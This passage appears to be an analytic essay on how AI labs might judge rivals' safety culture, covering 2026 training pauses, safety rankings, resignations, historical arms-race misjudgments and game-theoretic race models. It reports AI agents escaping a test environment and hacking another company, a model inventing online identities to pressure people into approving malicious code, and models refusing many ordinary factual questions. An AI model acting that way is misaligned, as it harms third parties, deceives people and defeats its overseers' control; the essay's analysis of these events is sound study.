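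Anthropic's military work shows how people can disagree about a lab's values while agreeing that it is relatively careful. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine AI companies but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model in the strike, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Someone could think that Anthropic tests its models well and still reject those red lines.

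### Whose values count

OpenAI would presumably judge a rival by OpenAI's own values. In November 2026 the labs publicly debated whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Five days later OpenAI gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence.

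Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He thinks AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's official positions are much closer than the argument suggests, since both call for people to stay in control. Some employees' beliefs about the distant future are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with AGI, and Altman and Wang run companies that compete with Anthropic. But if OpenAI wanted a reason to call Anthropic's values unacceptable, it could cite those employees' beliefs.

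In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, though it did not yet know how to arrange this. That statement suggests a fairer test of a rival, which is whether it would accept limits set by other people, even if it does not share OpenAI's values. Amodei says he would accept such limits, but this is weak evidence because any executive could say the same.

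### What makes a signal costly

A careless lab can make the same public statements about safety as a careful one. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Endorsing a letter requires very little of a company, so it is weak evidence of care.

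A costly signal is an action that a lab without the quality in question could not afford. Let c be the cost of the action, G what the lab gains by looking careful, and v the value that a careful lab places on the extra safety. A careless lab will act if G > c, and a careful one if G + v > c. The action therefore distinguishes them only if

G < c < G + v

If a reputation for care is worth $300 million to a lab, it will accept a delay that costs $200 million even if it places no value on safety. It will accept a delay that costs $500 million only if it values the extra safety at more than $200 million.

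In 2026 a reputation for care was valuable because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and lawmakers were threatening to act. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies. That is sensible, but a careless lab would also want to maintain that confidence.

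### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI slowed down after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and it had not yet resumed many experiments with Astra.

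Even a careless lab could probably have accepted a two-week pause. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, two weeks is less than one point of progress, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. Just over a week earlier, according to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI's agents had also just hacked another company, and any lab would need time to repair its systems after that.

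The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence, although OpenAI did not say how long it would last. The new monitoring is also better evidence. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so the same chips can do only about 83% as much of that work. A careless lab would have good reason to drop the monitoring once public attention had moved on, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept it.

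By September OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival labs. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing, because it can use the chips freed from training to serve customers.

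### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic at first seemed less willing to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14 Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. A careless lab could have paused under the same pressure, since this pause also followed security incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

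Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November to January is more persuasive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay would last six weeks or more, was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and wasn't prompted by any incident. Six weeks of progress is worth about two points on Epoch AI's index, almost half the lead Fable 5.2 had over GPT-6 Astra when it came out. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, after Anthropic had sold its shares, so the announcement can't have raised the offer price.

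A careless lab would find such a delay harder to accept, particularly if it was behind. But it could still cite safety when the real cause was a shortage of chips or a problem with its data. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models while it waits, and the delay supports Amodei's campaign for new laws. The evidence for his explanation of the delay is mostly his own word.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, before the summer's incidents. This must have slowed its product development. However, better security also protects trade secrets, which even a careless lab would want to protect.

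### Incident reports and withdrawn promises

A lab often has little choice about publishing an incident report, even though doing so is embarrassing. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents, and the UK institute itself disclosed that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, according to a news report republished by US Rep. Lieu's office. Even a careless lab would have had to respond in either case.

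The details OpenAI volunteered are better evidence. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and a lab concerned only with its image would have left it out. The admission is also evidence that OpenAI had been less careful before the incident than it should have been.

Comparing labs by the number of incidents they report can make a more careless lab look safer. A lab that has 10 incidents and detects 9 will have more to report than a lab that has 30 and detects 3.

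A safety pledge is weak evidence of a lab's safety culture if the lab can withdraw it before having to keep it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. A careless lab could easily have made such a pledge, so the original pledges deserve little credit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, concluded more harshly that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

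Yet within about two months of the report's June cut-off for evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training without waiting for anyone else. Their promises were therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, since they sometimes did less than they had promised and sometimes more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

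Political spending can also cast doubt on a lab's public statements. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and aims to discourage AI regulation. One executive's donation doesn't settle what the company wants, but giving money to oppose regulation costs more than endorsing a letter in favour of slowing down.

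### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the latest as of the start of December. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is its average across six areas, where 4.0 is an A.

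| Lab | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Preparation for existential risk | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | D |

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai scored between 0.33 and 0.88. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is large enough to take seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer, and they received the same grade for existential risk, the area most relevant to a promise about AGI.

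A company's score depends partly on how much it publishes. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. xAI did not answer the survey this time, which may be a sign of carelessness, but a careful and secretive lab would lose marks too.

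Some of the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades to a rival that wants to know what happens at a lab when safety conflicts with a launch date. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

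The evidence ends on June 3, before the summer's break-ins and pauses. The next edition could therefore look quite different.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

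Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It judged the reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to bypass their safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes.

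Anthropic and OpenAI each published findings that favoured the other, which is good evidence that a lab can judge a rival fairly when no promise depends on the answer. Such judgments also require some cooperation from the rival. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

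These results are now out of date, but outsiders can repeat such tests on newer models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests measure a lab's products, so they can't show whether the lab would delay a dangerous internal model. A careless lab might release a well-behaved model because customers like it.

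### What insiders say

Staff know much more about a lab's culture than a competitor does. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

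Coxon probably gave up a lot by leaving Anthropic shortly before it sold shares, which makes the warning more likely to be sincere. But Coxon knew OpenAI mainly from the outside, unlike Anthropic, and criticized both labs, which does little to help a rival decide which is more careful. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and defended its efforts, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

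OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a similar concession that month, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. People so senior rarely include their own company in such a criticism, but he too was describing the whole field.

David Robinson's resignation is more direct evidence about OpenAI's culture. Digital Market Reports reported in October that Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The August pause supports the claim that it slows down. Robinson's criticism is still a reason to trust OpenAI's safety reports somewhat less, because he knew how the company produced them. The Safety Index also relies on such documents.

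A count of resignations can mislead a rival because it depends on how many safety researchers a lab employs. If 2% of a careful lab's 200 safety researchers resign publicly each year, and 10% of a careless lab's ten do, the careful lab will have four resignations and the careless lab one. The Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a lack of resignations there would be weak evidence about its culture. Staff may also keep quiet because they fear dismissal, a concern that grew more serious when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

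### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, has dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

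The charge about pausing is true, but the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, since the company published the new policy. Most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so a long list of names adds little to the public evidence. The list also isn't independent of the Safety Index. David Krueger, one of the Index's seven graders, signed the statement, as did the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed.

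Anthropic can rank first on the Index with a C+ and still be unsafe, because the whole industry may be careless. The signatories single out Anthropic for presenting itself as an AI safety company, but they also describe its rivals as racing, so their statement is not evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind is more careful.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's strategy in his essay on pacing. He described the strategy as showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them, and denied that it meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes, but wrote that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The pretraining delay is a good example if his explanation of it is true. But a lab can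 give up part of its lead and still be racing, and the essay does not show that Anthropic would give up the rest.

### Will a lab ever judge a rival safe enough?

A sceptic could argue that none of this evidence matters, because no lab will ever decide that a competitor qualifies. A lab has an incentive to find fault, since a favourable judgement could oblige it to stop competing or delay its own models. The standard is vague enough for the lab to tighten it after seeing the evidence, and the evidence about every competitor is mixed, so the lab can always find something to object to.

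A small bias would often be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose OpenAI starts with even odds that a rival is careful. It assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 to a six-week delay, 1.5 to a high safety rating and 0.6 to a researcher's resignation. The odds become 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8, or a probability of 64%. If OpenAI dismisses the delay as publicity and the rating as paperwork, neither of which would be absurd, those two ratios become 1 and the probability falls to 38%.

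Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is even easier to escape, because it applies only if every relevant competitor passes. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time. Going by the Index's grades, SpaceXAI alone could prevent the promise from taking effect.

But the argument depends on every standard being vague, and some are not. OpenAI could ask whether a rival is at least as careful as OpenAI itself. On the Index's overall scores, Anthropic would pass. If Google DeepMind applied the same test, two rivals would pass, and if Anthropic did, none would. With a relative standard, a very careless lab would approve of almost anyone, but no lab could demand perfection only from its competitors.

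Anthropic also needs much less evidence to act on its promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards, because it only has to find one safeguard that is significantly better and affordable, not approve of the whole company. OpenAI's risk assessment would be a reasonable place to look, since OpenAI leads the Index in that area for running a broader set of tests and working with a wider range of outside testers.

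Labs could also agree on tests in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the other labs, which pause related work. They resume once they have taken adequate precautions and reached agreed safety thresholds. Labs would not have to judge each other's character, but in the voluntary version only public pressure would make them comply. OpenAI has called for frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, which it compares to building codes.

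The sceptic is therefore probably right about a lab that writes its own standard and applies it alone while its business is at stake. OpenAI could make its promise much more credible by naming an outside judge and a minimum standard now, before it knows which rival would benefit.

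## Misjudged rivals and the effect on a race

The US government has repeatedly had to judge how close a secretive rival was to a dangerous weapon. In four important cases it was badly wrong, at least for a time, even though it had spies, aircraft and eventually satellites, which no AI company has. Even an accurate judgement doesn't always make a race safer, because a competitor that learns the race is close may cut corners.

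### The German atomic bomb

In 1942 American scientists began to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to HistoryNet, they were afraid because German scientists had made the key discovery, had started work on uranium two years before the Americans, and, after an Allied raid, had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. These facts showed that Germany was doing nuclear research, but not that it was building a bomb.

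According to the Nuclear Museum, unless officials definitely knew otherwise, they assumed that Germany's best scientists and engineers were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry. They feared that Germany was as much as two years ahead. Their own secrecy made the assumption hard to check, because military intelligence officers weren't allowed to know enough about atomic energy to analyse German progress.

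In fact, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research, established this in November 1944, when it reached the University of Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists worked. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but their papers helped convince Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

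A correct estimate had existed for more than a year by then. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports that British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They apparently made little effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they were told. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how German physicists also misjudged the race. Ten of them, interned in England, believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

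### Joseph Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He came to doubt that Germany could win the race, but stayed because he couldn't be sure it wouldn't find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The project's security officers made him keep his reason secret, so he told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland.

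Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left for this reason. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay about leaving, lists the reasons others gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

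Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research, said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) cite the remark in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Anthropic's "in the lead" scenario requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have the technology, and the Alsos finding came very close to that. The finding had almost no effect on the Manhattan Project, because by 1944 the project had other purposes and its leaders had never promised to stop. Anthropic has made a promise, but it also has customers and shareholders who would want it to continue whatever it learned about its rivals.

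### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that American intelligence agencies, scientists and political leaders had agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date. On September 20, three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one.

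Houghton asks why the Americans misjudged the Soviet project so badly only five years after they had correctly assessed the German one. After the war they dismantled much of their atomic intelligence organisation because they assumed they had years to rebuild it. Several agencies then collected scraps of information about the Soviet project, and analysts guessed the rest, often from American and German experience alone. The analysts predicted a late date for a Soviet bomb, which made the threat look distant and gave the government little reason to improve its intelligence. A lab that believes a rival is years behind could make the same mistake and hardly watch it.

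Soviet spies had also obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the spying probably explains no more than half of the error.

Rotblat had reasoned much like the analysts. He thought that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans couldn't build it first. He was right about Germany, but the same kind of inference failed for a country that could copy the American work. Some outsiders made a related mistake about DeepSeek when they judged it by the chips it was known to have.

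### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

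The evidence was mostly Soviet statements, test launches and guesses about how fast factories could work. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites began sending back pictures in August 1960, which let analysts look for launch sites across much more of the country. In September 1961 they cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Soviet Union had four missiles that year and the United States had 40.

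Khrushchev's bluff was meant to make the Americans think they were too far behind to compete, but they responded by building missiles faster. They kept building after learning in 1961 that they were ahead, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles.

### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, and claims by an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. The tubes were in fact for rockets, and Curveball had invented the laboratories.

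On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about this because he wanted to deter Iran.

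The inspectors' failure to find weapons should have made everyone less confident that Iraq had them, but many people took it as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. Suppose the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding nothing if Iraq had weapons, and a 100% chance if it had none. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons should have become 82% sure. The inspections alone didn't justify certainty that Iraq was disarmed.

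In 2005 a presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor information and analysts' attachment to their assumptions. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but thought they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt.

### Four kinds of error

Each case involved more than one kind of error, but a different kind stands out in each. Similar errors could easily happen with AI companies.

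| Error | Clearest example | How a lab could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Analysts dated the Soviet bomb largely from American and German experience | It judges a rival by its released models and misses a better internal one |
| Bluff | Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production | It believes a rival that hints at AGI to impress investors |
| Worst-case assumptions | Officials assumed that all of German industry was behind a bomb | It treats every quiet lab as a lab with a secret breakthrough |
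| Motivated reading | Officials who already believed Iraq was armed explained away the inspectors' results | It wants to keep racing, so it decides that its rivals are reckless |

Self-interest may also have inflated the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles, because a large Soviet force strengthened its case for getting more missiles. The Army and Navy, which had less to gain, gave much lower figures.

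In three of the four cases, the Americans overestimated their rival. This doesn't prove that overestimates are more common, since historians write more about famous misjudgments than about routine estimates that were correct. Pessimists are also sometimes right, as Flerov was about the American bomb.

A worst-case assumption about a careful rival would lead OpenAI to stop competing but would free Anthropic from its duty to delay.

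The comparison with AI companies has limits. AI labs can test their competitors' products and often hire their researchers, which the Allies couldn't do with Nazi Germany. A lab therefore starts with much better information about its competitors, except about their internal models. Unlike the Allied governments, however, it can't legally use spies.

The goal is also less clear for AGI than it was for the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion leaves fallout that a distant aircraft can detect, which is how the Americans discovered the Soviet test. Physicists could also work out roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AGI. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939–1940, but by 1942 they had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb.

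Finally, the Americans would never have helped the German or Soviet project, so they didn't have to decide whether either was careful enough to deserve assistance. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how well an outsider can judge a rival's safety culture.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Suppose a lab did know exactly how far ahead or behind it was. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to ask how such knowledge affects the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

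score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The second team will therefore stay behind only if

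s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. If it takes more precautions than that, the second team will overtake it by taking fewer.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

A race that both teams know to be very close leaves almost no room for safety. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a lab's capability or enmity on these scales. They also depend on the assumption that every precaution slows a lab down. Some precautions don't, and a lab that prevents its agents from breaking into other companies may avoid having to pause later.

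### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of information. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, so a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

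With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains εes/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies this formula and those for the other two levels to three races.

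| Race | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The figures are average risks of disaster. In the first race, a team that knows neither team's capability gains too little from cutting corners to take the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, but it then wins only if the other team's capability is also low. When both teams know both capabilities, a close race is dangerous even if both teams are very capable.

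In this model, the race is always safest when no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own, but a lab can't choose to forget its own capability. The more practical comparison is between private and full information (the last two columns), and which is safer depends on the race. In the third race, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill, full information is safer.

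### When disclosure helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using rival countries in place of teams. If one country's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and nearly 100% if m is 30.

Disclosure is safer when luck affects who wins, because cutting corners then no longer guarantees victory. In the main example, compared with a race in which each country knows only its own capabilities, disclosing both countries' capabilities reduces the risk of disaster if m is below 6 and increases it if m is above 6. Disclosure tends to help when it reveals a large gap, because the weaker side has less reason to compete, and to do harm when it reveals a small one.

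Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to launch a satellite of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing what missiles it had. This example is doubtful, because most of the American build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead.

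People who are behind may also be less willing to give up than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game is poor evidence of what a company would do, but it is a reason to doubt that telling a lab it is losing will make it more cautious.

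Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. If so, disclosure would be most dangerous when OpenAI's two-year trigger applies. It is unclear how decisive the AI race is in 2026. If automated research can turn a three-month lead into a much larger one, small differences matter a lot and m is high. But the forecasters' disagreement about what AGI still needs suggests that luck will play a large part.

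Both models leave out an important benefit of information because each side chooses its safety level only once, whereas real labs can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is great enough, both firms may keep to the safe pace because each knows that speeding up would make the other race too.

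Hidden internal models weaken this threat. If a firm's progress stays hidden for L months, it can race for L months before its rival notices, and it gains

hidden lead = L × (1 − g)

where g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firm's top speed. With a six-month delay and safety research at half speed, the hidden lead is worth three months of racing. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is low, they can't do so however short it is, and if the danger is high enough, they can do so however long it is.

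However, faster news of a rival's stop can also make an agreement to stop collapse. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats stopping as permanent and lets each firm suspect that the other will never stop. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop travels slowly. If it travels somewhat faster, each prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, and the agreement collapses. Agreement becomes possible again only when news travels about four times as fast as it did at the point of collapse, because a firm that stops first can then expect a willing rival to follow quickly.

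### What a stand-down commitment changes

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't leave the race. OpenAI's Charter clause would let the second team withdraw, so information about rivals' capabilities could lower the risk instead of raising it. In a race between two teams with full enmity and a μ of 2, full information produces a 42% risk. If the second team always withdraws when the capability gap is below 0.5, as it is in 44% of races, and the leader then takes every precaution, the average risk falls to 8%. If the second team withdraws in only half of those races, and the leader can tell when it has, the risk is 25%, still below the 33% for teams that know only their own capabilities.

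The clause could also lower enmity. OpenAI's promise to assist a value-aligned, safety-conscious project implies that it would be nearly as happy with that project's success as with its own. In the two-team calculation, only the second team's enmity limits the leader's safety, so a sincere promise from a second-place OpenAI would help even if the leader disliked OpenAI intensely. Sharing profits might have a similar effect, because the loser would gain something from the winner's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the same model to study a promise to share profits.

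The second team's promise to stand down is hardest to keep after the leader has slowed down. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1. If the race continues, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the outcome is worth 0.1 to the second team. If the second team stands down, the leader can be completely safe, and the outcome is worth 0.5 to the second team. But if the second team secretly starts again, it can overtake the leader with a safety level of almost 0.9, which is worth almost 0.9 to it. The leader would therefore be foolish to slow down unless it could check that the second team had stopped.

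A lab that gets something in return for standing down has less reason to cheat. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under OpenAI's clause, the lab that stops instead helps the lab that continues, although a case-by-case agreement could give OpenAI something in return.

Other competitors reduce the benefit. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, the safety level the leader can maintain rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when the second team withdraws. If the second team also helps the leader and increases its capability by 0.2, the level rises to 0.5. This is a large improvement, but the risk of disaster is still 50%.

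Anthropic's "in the lead" promise changes much less, because in this model a lab that knows how far ahead it is already uses its lead for safety. The promise would matter if Anthropic were otherwise tempted to extend its lead. But it doesn't apply when two labs are almost level, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions could help then if all of them were careful, since it would stop Anthropic from winning by taking fewer.

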